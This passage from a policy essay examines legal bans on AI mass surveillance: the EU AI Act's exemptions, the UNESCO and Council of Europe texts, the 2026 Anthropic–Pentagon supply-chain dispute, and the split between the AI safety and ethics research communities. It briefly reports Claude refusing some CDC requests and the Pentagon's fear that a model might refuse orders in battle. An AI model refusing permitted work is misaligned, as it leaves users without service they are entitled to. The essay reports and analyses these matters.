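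In an urgent case, the police may start first and ask for permission within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data. But in the threshold models, arresting one person the night before can prevent a whole protest, so a day may be enough time for a government to stop one. Stopping a peaceful protest isn't one of the three permitted purposes, so the government would have to misuse the clause, but the judge would refuse only after the arrest.

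Some governments are now using the exceptions. Biometric Update's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* describes an Italian decree that allows live recognition to prevent specific threats and find missing people. Police must create a new database for each event and delete it after a fixed period, which makes it harder to build a permanent list. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, which studied six countries including Italy, warned of "how quickly measures framed as exceptional can start to feel routine".

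### What Article 5 leaves out

The ban on live recognition wouldn't stop police from tracking down protesters afterwards, as Moscow police did in 2021, because searching recordings after the event isn't real-time identification. Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules* reports that other kinds of remote identification can count as high-risk, which means the Act permits them but attaches duties. EU lawmakers agreed to postpone those duties until December 2027, according to Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics*. Someone deciding whether to join a demonstration may find the prospect of arrest a week later just as frightening as arrest on the spot.

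Article 5 also does little to restrict AI that reads people's messages. It forbids AI that infers a person's political opinions from biometric data, such as a face, but it contains no similar ban on inferring them from messages. Amodei's list of everyone who disagrees with the government could be compiled from messages alone.

The ban on social scoring comes closer. It covers AI that classifies people over time by their behaviour or predicted characteristics, but only if the score leads to treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the setting in which the data was collected. A government would probably break this rule if it refused passports to everyone on Amodei's list, but probably not if it only compiled the list and kept it for later, although data protection law might still forbid that.

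The drafters wanted to protect people from particular abuses, so none of this means that they made a mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the rights that the European Commission considers at stake: privacy, data protection, equality, non-discrimination and the rights of the child. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the bans on police use of biometrics and crime prediction rest on the EU's power to protect personal data, while the other bans rest on its power to regulate the internal market. Neither legal basis depends on how long a tyranny might last.

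### The exemption for national security

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The exemption applies regardless of who uses the AI, so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service. The Act's *Recital 24* justifies the exemption by citing the treaty article that leaves national security to the member states.

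The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. A company that sells the same face-recognition system to the police and to an intelligence service has to comply with the Act, according to the Commission's guidelines. But an intelligence service can avoid the Act by ordering a separate version.

*The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exemption contravenes earlier EU case law, so a court might narrow it. It also predicts practical problems, because national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which is ordinary police work. Verfassungsblog traces the wording to the final stages of the negotiations. Until a court rules on the exemption, a government facing large protests has an obvious reason to call them a threat to national security.

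Where the Act applies, companies that break Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Yet the Future of Privacy Forum found that a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them. Enforcement can also be split among several regulators within a country. Ireland, for instance, planned to divide it among its central bank, its data protection commission and the regulators for the media and the workplace.

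Lawmakers can extend the list. They have added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, which applies from 2 December 2026. People can complain to the authorities about breaches or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### UNESCO and the Council of Europe

In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, it explicitly calls for a ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. This is the broadest ban governments have endorsed, covering more than facial recognition and police use, but it isn't binding. China is a member state, and five years later Anthropic was still catching users there who were using its model to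 score people's posts by political sensitivity.

A binding treaty from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. It requires its parties to keep their use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove would surely violate the democracy requirement. However, the treaty doesn't ban mass surveillance by name. It calls on each country to consider whether any uses of AI need a ban, and it lets countries exempt activities that protect national security, provided they still respect human-rights law.

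### Three proposals

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* began in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories. The campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) announced its demand for an international agreement by the end of 2026. It offers mass surveillance as an example of a possible red line. However, the campaign endorses no specific line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats, so signatories may disagree with the example.

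By late July 2026, the organisers had held six workshops and talks with diplomats from over twenty countries, but there was no agreement. Their petition calls for red lines to be operating, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but the route they suggest would lead by then only to a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them.

Mass surveillance also seems to have faded from the discussion. The organisers report that the same six dangers came up independently at every workshop:

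- help with weapons of mass destruction
- loss of control over AI
- cyberattacks
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- harm to children

The participants may have thought that existing texts already dealt with surveillance or expected governments to refuse a ban. Either way, the list gives little reason to hope that a surveillance ban will be among the first that countries agree on.

*Drawing the Line*, a proposal from the rights organisation Global Partners Digital, is firmer because it calls for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. Because that ban is limited to biometrics, as in the EU, it would not cover a system that reads messages, though the proposal's general ban on uses that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights might.

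Amodei is the only one of the three who bases his argument mainly on permanence. He says large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should count as a crime against humanity "in some cases", but doesn't specify which. In the United States, he would support new civil-liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment.

Amodei's red line covers *domestic* mass surveillance. He also wants democracies to arm themselves with AI, within limits, and to have their intelligence services use it to weaken autocracies from the inside. He says democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. It isn't clear whether this rule would stop an American agency from reading the messages of everyone in another country. If it wouldn't, the agency would have software that could read Americans' messages too. Amodei recognises the danger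 and compares armed democracies to an immune system that may turn on the body. But his red line restricts how a government uses AI surveillance, so a government could have the ability to surveil its own citizens without crossing that line.

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. A commercial motive is a reason to look closely at an exception that lets the company keep supplying intelligence services, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

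| Text | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Main exceptions | Stated reason | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Companies and public authorities in the EU | Scraping faces for databases; live identification by police; social scoring | Serious crimes, urgent threats and missing people (live identification); national security and defence (everything) | Fundamental rights | Fines by national authorities |
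| UNESCO Recommendation | Nobody | Mass surveillance and social scoring | None stated | Human rights and dignity | None |
| Council of Europe treaty | Countries that ratify it | AI use incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | National security; defence | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Reports to the other parties |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | All countries, if they agree | Undecided; mass surveillance is an example | Undecided | Severe, possibly irreversible harm | National law and an international inspectorate |
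| Global Partners Digital | Governments, under human-rights law | Biometric mass surveillance, among other uses | None in its definition | Human rights | None yet |
| Amodei | Democracies first, then everyone | Domestic mass surveillance | Foreign intelligence, within limits | Tyranny that nobody can escape | National law, taboo, perhaps criminal trials |

### Whom a lock-in ban has to bind

Exemptions for national security matter much more to the lock-in argument than to the rights argument. A law that stops the police from scanning crowds but exempts the intelligence service still protects people's rights by preventing some abuses. The risk of permanent tyranny remains, however, because a ruler needs only one agency that can watch everybody.

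A ruler would most likely choose an intelligence service to run the surveillance, because it already works in secret, usually answers to the head of government, and can be exempted by governments under both the EU and Council of Europe texts. The ruler would still need police to make arrests, but the intelligence service could give them names without explaining how it got them. A ban on police use would therefore not be much of an obstacle unless courts insisted on knowing where the names came from.

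A ban designed to prevent lock-in would therefore have to go further than Article 5. It would have to cover intelligence services and the armed forces. It would also have to forbid building the system as well as using it, because a ruler who intends to ignore the law can start using an existing system overnight. Somebody outside the government would need the right to inspect, and the head of government couldn't be allowed to suspend the ban by declaring an emergency. Amodei suggests that branches of government other than the executive might have to oversee autonomous weapons, and the same could apply to surveillance systems.

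Treating mass surveillance as a crime against humanity would at least target the ruler responsible for it. The International Criminal Court can try heads of state, who have no immunity under its statute. But China, Russia and the United States haven't joined the court, and a ruler whose surveillance works well is unlikely to be tried there.

Such a strict ban would rule out the monitoring that Bostrom thinks might be necessary if mass destruction became easy, and it would restrict the foreign intelligence that democracies use against real enemies. This may be why nobody has proposed it in full. Still, if a government accepts the lock-in argument but exempts its own intelligence service, its ban leaves out the body that the argument is about.

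### Would the worst governments obey?

The *Global Call* argues that red lines are feasible because even rival governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders. It cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared chemical weapons, over 72,000 tonnes. Amodei is generally sceptical about international cooperation on AI, but he makes an exception for biological weapons because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks".

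This reasoning works against a ban on surveillance. A plague endangers a dictator, but surveillance of his subjects makes him safer, so a ban would require him to give up something he wants. Cheating would also be easier, because a camera network that manages traffic can also follow dissidents, whereas inspectors can watch a tank of nerve gas being burned. Statewatch's *Cop out* says that even in Europe, the development of AI for security agencies remains largely hidden from public view.

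An invented example shows how much compliance matters. Suppose, as in an earlier illustration, that AI surveillance adds a 1 in 1,600 chance of permanent tyranny. Suppose also that existing autocracies account for 70% of that added risk, and democracies that later turn authoritarian account for 30%. A ban that halves the risk in democracies and has no effect elsewhere removes 15% of the total, which lowers the chance of permanent tyranny by about 1 in 10,700. If the ban exempts intelligence services, and so removes only a tenth of the risk in democracies, it removes 3% of the total and lowers the chance by about 1 in 53,000.

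These figures may be too pessimistic, because a ban in some countries could also affect what happens in others. Supporters of a ban give three arguments that it would.

### Suppliers and exports

A government that refuses to obey a ban may still depend on companies that must obey it. Amodei's main proposal is to stop selling chips, chip-making tools and data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He argues that China is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will very likely arrive during that time.

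This could slow a country that is trying to build AI powerful enough to conquer other countries. It would do less to prevent surveillance, which needs far fewer chips. In the earlier example, reading everything that 50 million people say and write took 667 billion tokens a day, or 7.7 million a second. If one chip can read 5,000 tokens a second, the government would need about 1,500 chips. China has 28 times as many people and would need about 43,000, which is fewer than the largest AI data centres contain.

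The evidence on exports is also discouraging, because a government that loses one supplier can often turn to another or run a model on its own computers, as the surveillance trade and the system in Mali showed. The EU's ban on selling prohibited systems applies only to its own market, and Article 5 bans police use of live face recognition but not its sale. A stricter export law could close that gap, but it would work best on equipment that few countries can make, which doesn't include ordinary cameras or small language models.

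### Stigma

Amodei hopes that democracies will restrain themselves and that their example will grow into an international taboo. The *Global Call* cites the treaties against landmines and nuclear weapons, which smaller countries and campaigners achieved although the largest military powers refused to join. These treaties show that a coalition can make a rule without the great powers, but not that the great powers will follow it.

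Early signs of a taboo against surveillance are poor. China supported the UNESCO text, but its police have announced their face recognition purchases in a public database of contracts, which suggests they weren't ashamed of them. A taboo might influence engineers and companies more than dictators. One supplier, Anthropic, refused to remove limits on domestic surveillance from its Pentagon contract, though it did so in a democracy.

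Stigma may also conflict with the other parts of Amodei's plan. He mentions a stronger version of his position, that autocracy is no longer an acceptable form of government. A Chinese official who hears this has little reason to help write a shared rule while American companies withhold chips and American spies use AI to undermine his government. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that if AI is as dangerous as its makers say, competition between great powers is suicidally reckless and only cooperation can help. But cooperation needs the agreement of the same governments, and surveillance is the issue on which they have the least to gain from agreeing.

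### Backsliding in democracies

The most promising reply is that a ban could be useful even if it doesn't restrain the Chinese government, because it could prevent a democracy from building a system that a later, worse government would inherit. A new government could repeal the ban, but it would then have to buy the equipment, link the databases and train the staff. If that took longer than its term of office, voters would get a chance to remove it before the system was running. The delay would be much shorter in a country that already had the cameras and the records, since software is the quickest part to add.

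Another advantage of a ban in EU law is that no single country can repeal it. Hungary tested this in 2025, when its parliament effectively outlawed Pride marches and allowed face recognition against people who attended them. In ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025), rights groups called this a direct breach of Article 5. Hungarian law classes attendance as an infraction, which is far less serious than the crimes for which the Act permits live face recognition.

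The European Commission was more cautious. Its spokesperson said the answer depended on whether the police used live or retrospective recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped create the Act, thought the amended law appeared to allow live use and so clearly fell under the ban. In EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary*, the groups called for proceedings against Hungary and an order from the EU's highest court to suspend the use of the laws until it ruled. At the end of September 2025, months after the laws had passed, they were still asking the Commission to begin. Article 5 gave the marchers a legal argument that the Hungarian parliament couldn't remove, but it might fail if the police filmed the march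 and identified people the next day.

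## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The United States has no equivalent of Article 5. One of the few explicit limits on AI mass surveillance by its armed forces was a clause in the terms of use of Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier. The Pentagon accepted the clause for months, then demanded that Anthropic remove it. On paper, the clause went further than European law in one respect. It applied to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, while the EU exempts intelligence agencies.

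### From a contract clause to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin describes most of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill people without a human making the decision.

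In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar clause.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

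Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The following morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

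Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under each law go to a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case before her continued. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military gets vital technology during a war with Iran.

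### The government's case

The Pentagon denied planning the mass surveillance that worried Anthropic. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and noted that this is illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the rules. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

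This is a serious argument. Congress makes the law, courts interpret it, and voters can remove a president who abuses it, but Amodei is unelected. If a company can forbid a lawful use of AI because it thinks surveillance is dangerous, another company could forbid one for reasons that Anthropic's supporters would hate.

The government also argued that refusals could endanger soldiers. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, complains in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) of the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful military uses. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. A general in the middle of an operation could reasonably find that unacceptable.

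The evidence that Anthropic had endangered anything was weaker. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but according to Lin's order, the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and the government identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

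A contract clause also can't make software refuse an order. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and it couldn't alter the model or switch it off once the Pentagon had installed it. This addresses the fear that Anthropic could sabotage the model, but it also means that the limit on surveillance depended on the Pentagon keeping its promise. If a military agency had secretly broken that promise, Anthropic probably wouldn't have found out.

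### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave two reasons for the surveillance limit. One was that Claude might make mistakes, such as collecting more information about Americans than the user intended. The other was that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Its main concern here was that AI can link data the government can lawfully buy and infer people's health, religion and friendships from it.

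If Claude became reliable enough, the first reason would disappear but the second would become stronger, because a system that made fewer mistakes would be better at watching people. Only the second reason supports a permanent red line like the one Amodei defends in his essay.

It also explains why Parnell's assurance didn't settle the matter. If the law already prohibited everything that Anthropic's clause prohibited, the Pentagon would have given up very little by accepting it. The clause matters only for lawful surveillance that Anthropic would still call mass surveillance. Suppose an agency buys the location records of every phone near American military bases to look for foreign spies. That would be mass surveillance, but government lawyers might well consider it legal and ordinary counter-intelligence.

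The example also shows why officials might dislike the clause even if they don't want to spy on dissidents. They would have to guess or ask how Anthropic would classify each borderline case. Congress could remove the uncertainty by deciding what the government may do with data it buys. That would also answer the objection that a company is making policy.

Michael has since described the restrictions more broadly. In November, he said Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But Lin says, in an account she describes as undisputed, that only the limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare remained at issue by the end of the negotiations. The Pentagon's case would be much stronger if the two sides had been fighting over the broader restrictions Michael described.

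### Two rulings on the same facts

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and the Fifth Amendment by denying the company a fair hearing. The law behind this designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin thought a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms didn't fit that description. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and was relying instead on its lack of "trust" in Anthropic.

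Her ruling removed the wider blacklist, including Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with Anthropic. It also covered orders by eight other agencies, according to MeriTalk. But it left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, two to one, under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law refers to the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this person needn't have hostile motives. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a battle. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent.

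The courts' different conclusions about sabotage can be compatible, because the two laws are worded differently. Their conclusions about free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that the government acted because Anthropic had criticised it, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that the government acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term, and saw no causal connection with the criticism.

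The Pentagon had demanded the term for months, and the deadline concerned the contract, which supports the D.C. Circuit's explanation. But a customer who dislikes a contract can decline to sign it. Hegseth tried to stop thousands of other companies from dealing with Anthropic at all, and he announced this in a post about Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". That is easier to explain as punishment. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower measure, not this attempted ban.

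Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the appeals court for relying on Anthropic's ability to influence Claude during training, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model afterwards. Every supplier influences its product while making it. The firm asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk.

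Both courts were deciding how the government may treat a supplier that won't take part in AI mass surveillance, and neither decided whether that surveillance is lawful. A later court could rule that analysing bought records with AI is constitutional or unconstitutional without contradicting either decision.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling does, however, make it riskier for suppliers to limit how the government uses their products. According to a briefing for contractors on Mondaq, ordinary model training, safety guardrails and restrictions on use can all count as "manipulation" if they might deny the government a function it needs. An American company that refuses to help with surveillance could therefore lose its military business even if everyone agrees it acted in good faith.

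### After the rulings

About eight months after the designation, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. Before then, military operations in the Iran war had relied on Anthropic's models even after the talks had failed, according to CNBC reporting cited by Freedom Bunker. The government had also worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software. This continued reliance on Anthropic may show that the fear of sabotage was never sincere, or only that replacing a useful supplier takes time.

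Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Courts usually reject such requests, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by late November.

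Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company still raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November. A company with many other customers can survive refusing the Pentagon, but a small firm that sells mainly to the military probably couldn't, and it would know this when deciding whether to object.

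### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In principles published in July, it said its defence contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology for mass domestic surveillance", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI also said the contracts don't allow the military to use its technology to direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions.

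Those limits sound at least as strict as Anthropic's, so it is puzzling that the Pentagon accepted them from one company and blacklisted another for insisting on them. Perhaps the government objected more to Anthropic than to the limits, as Lin's ruling suggests. Or the terms may differ despite the similar wording. A contract could define mass domestic surveillance as surveillance that is already illegal, in which case the ban would add no restriction beyond "all lawful uses". It could also let the Pentagon decide whether a particular search breaks the rule.

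Amodei took the second view. In an internal memo that later leaked, he called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed to "safety theater". His assessment isn't independent evidence, because OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken over some of Anthropic's business, and neither is OpenAI's summary of its own contracts. To compare the two companies' limits, one would need to know whether OpenAI's limit covers purchased data and who decides when a use has violated it.

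Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. He had an obvious reason to say this in a negotiation. But his January order gives every AI supplier the same choice Anthropic faced, and the Pentagon needs only one good supplier to accept its terms.

Suppose, for illustration, that five companies could do the work and each had a 50% chance of refusing. All five would refuse about one time in 32. If punishing the first company to refuse cut each of the others' chances of refusing to 20%, all five would refuse about one time in 1,250. Companies might also encourage each other to hold out, which would make it more likely that all five refused. But the system in Mali suggests that a government may not need any of them for surveillance.

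Anthropic's refusal still had some effect. It forced the US government to say publicly that it didn't want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, and may have made it harder for OpenAI to sign a contract that didn't mention such surveillance. These effects are modest compared with those of a law, which would bind the government and every supplier.

### Who supported Anthropic, and why

Fifteen outside groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit on 22 April, and one brief supporting the government followed a day later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, employees of OpenAI and Google, technology trade associations, investors, and a taxpayers' group.

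Some of Anthropic's supporters were mainly concerned about privacy. The brief by OpenAI and Google employees described a government able to monitor a whole population continuously. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also supported Anthropic, but in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) it objected to "closed-door contract negotiations" deciding how much surveillance people face. It blamed Congress for leaving Americans dependent on the whims of private companies. The Pentagon would agree that companies shouldn't decide this, but it sees that as a reason to reject Anthropic's clause.

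The free speech argument brought in supporters who might not care about the surveillance limit. Someone who thinks the NSA should analyse every record it can buy could still object to the government punishing a company for criticising it. The EFF joined a brief with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the libertarian Cato Institute, the First Amendment Lawyers Association and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group (FIRE, *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

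In October, the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to rehear the case. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) summarises their arguments that Anthropic's position helps America stay ahead in AI and conforms with Catholic teaching.

The fear of permanently entrenched power is harder to find among these reasons. It entered the court record through Amodei's essay, which warns of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and which the government submitted as part of its file on Anthropic. Few of the organisations that filed briefs work mainly on preventing an AI catastrophe. This is only weak evidence about what supporters believe, because a judge can't strike down a procurement decision over the risk of lasting tyranny, so even a lawyer who worried about that risk would write about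 the First Amendment.

Anthropic's limit also protected only Americans, so it would have allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of everyone else, within the terms on intelligence collection. This is a serious omission from a human-rights perspective. Global Partners Digital, for example, wants to ban biometric mass surveillance because it violates rights that people have regardless of nationality.

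But this omission may help explain why the support was so broad. A former CIA director can defend a ban on mass surveillance of Americans without opposing his old agency's foreign intelligence mission. If Anthropic had also refused to help surveil foreigners, some of the security officials would probably have sided with the Pentagon, though the rights groups would have had more reason for enthusiasm.

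The dispute shows that people with very different motives can defend the same company against the same government. It's much weaker evidence that they would support the same ban on surveillance. They were mostly defending a supplier's freedom to refuse without being punished, and many of them may have been reacting to the Trump administration rather than to surveillance. A better test would be a case in which the Pentagon quietly declined to renew a contract because the supplier set a limit on surveillance, and punished nobody. Free-speech lawyers and trade associations would then have little to complain about, so any remaining support for the supplier would more likely come from people who oppose the surveillance itself.

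## Whether the argument unites the rights and safety camps

To support Anthropic in court, people only had to agree that the government had treated a supplier unfairly. An alliance against mass surveillance would require the rights and safety camps to agree on more. They would have to back the same ban, so that one draft law could satisfy both. Each camp would have to argue for the ban without undermining what the other wants to protect. They would also have to make the same choice when preventing a catastrophe conflicts with respecting people's rights.

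Allies can accomplish a lot without agreeing about such conflicts. A civil-liberties group and a group that fears AI takeover could work together to get a law through Congress and discover their disagreement only when someone proposes an exception to it after a terrorist attack.

### How separate the two research communities are

In universities, the two camps correspond roughly to AI ethics and AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in these fields write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant matches. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, about 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% matched only ethics keywords, and fewer than 10% matched both.

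Roytburg and Miller then looked at the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. If the authors who worked in only one field had picked each other at random, the figure would have been about 50%, so the two fields are separate to some extent.

But 83.1% makes them look more separate than they are. The study also reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, these percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and

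(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%.

The numbers fit exactly, which suggests that the calculation leaves out everyone whose papers matched both sets of keywords. They make up 51% of the 4,564 regular authors and count as having worked on both subjects, though one stray keyword in one paper is enough to put someone in this group.

Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. Yet the figure was still 53% when the labels "safety" and "ethics" were assigned at random. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few AI researchers work with many others, whatever their subject. Better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected by five or fewer links, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

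Roytburg and Miller deliberately counted co-authors instead of citations, so their study can't show whether safety researchers read and use work on ethics. It also leaves out most of the lawyers and campaigners who lead much of the opposition to surveillance, since few of them publish at machine-learning conferences.

### Agreeing on a ban without agreeing on why

People who rarely work together can still support the same law. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) took up Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2019 call to join near-term and long-term concerns about AI. They argue that a divided community has less influence because policymakers start treating it as a collection of interest groups. They give the example of nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 reduced the field to a caricature. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s kept to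 a few concrete, shared goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty.

The disagreement over AI is partly about how much evidence a person needs before acting on an uncertain danger, and Stix and Maas don't expect anyone to settle that soon. They borrow an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people adopt a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. Such an agreement makes sense when the dispute looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. Governments drew up the Universal Declaration of Human Rights this way.

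One of their examples is very close to mass surveillance. They suggest that both communities could support restrictions on technology that lets authorities shape people's behaviour and values. People worried about the near term would want these restrictions to protect privacy and autonomy, and those worried about the long term, to prevent one generation from locking in its values.

There are signs that people already cooperate like this. Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, both signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The two camps' language is mixing too. In *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview published by the civil-society alliance CIVICUS, a data scientist who works with civil-society groups describes the purpose of red lines as "preventing catastrophic misuse",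 and his examples include mass surveillance and social scoring.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that nobody knows in advance where such agreements will break down, because the parties have avoided discussing their reasons. They add that an agreement may amount to a vague principle that commits nobody to anything. The *Global Call* is open to this objection because it doesn't define mass surveillance. Both camps can sign a statement against using AI for it, but some signatories would probably not support a rule that bars intelligence services from buying location records in bulk.

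It is also unclear how much the rights camp needs the lock-in argument. Roytburg and Miller point out that UNESCO's recommendation doesn't address long-term catastrophic risks. Human-rights arguments were still enough to get every member state to adopt it, though it isn't binding. The safety camp might help turn it into something binding by bringing new supporters and a strong reason to include intelligence services.

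### Present harms as a route to catastrophe

A more ambitious way to unite the camps is to argue that they are working on the same problem. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) examines how existing AI could worsen other existential risks. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further, describing how harms that are not existential on their own could add up to an existential catastrophe.

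She calls the usual story about AI and extinction "decisive". In it, somebody builds a superintelligent system with the wrong goals, and it quickly destroys or disempowers humanity. In her "accumulative" story, many weaker AI systems each do limited damage. Damage in one area worsens damage in others, and societies gradually lose their ability to recover from shocks. Eventually a shock they could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

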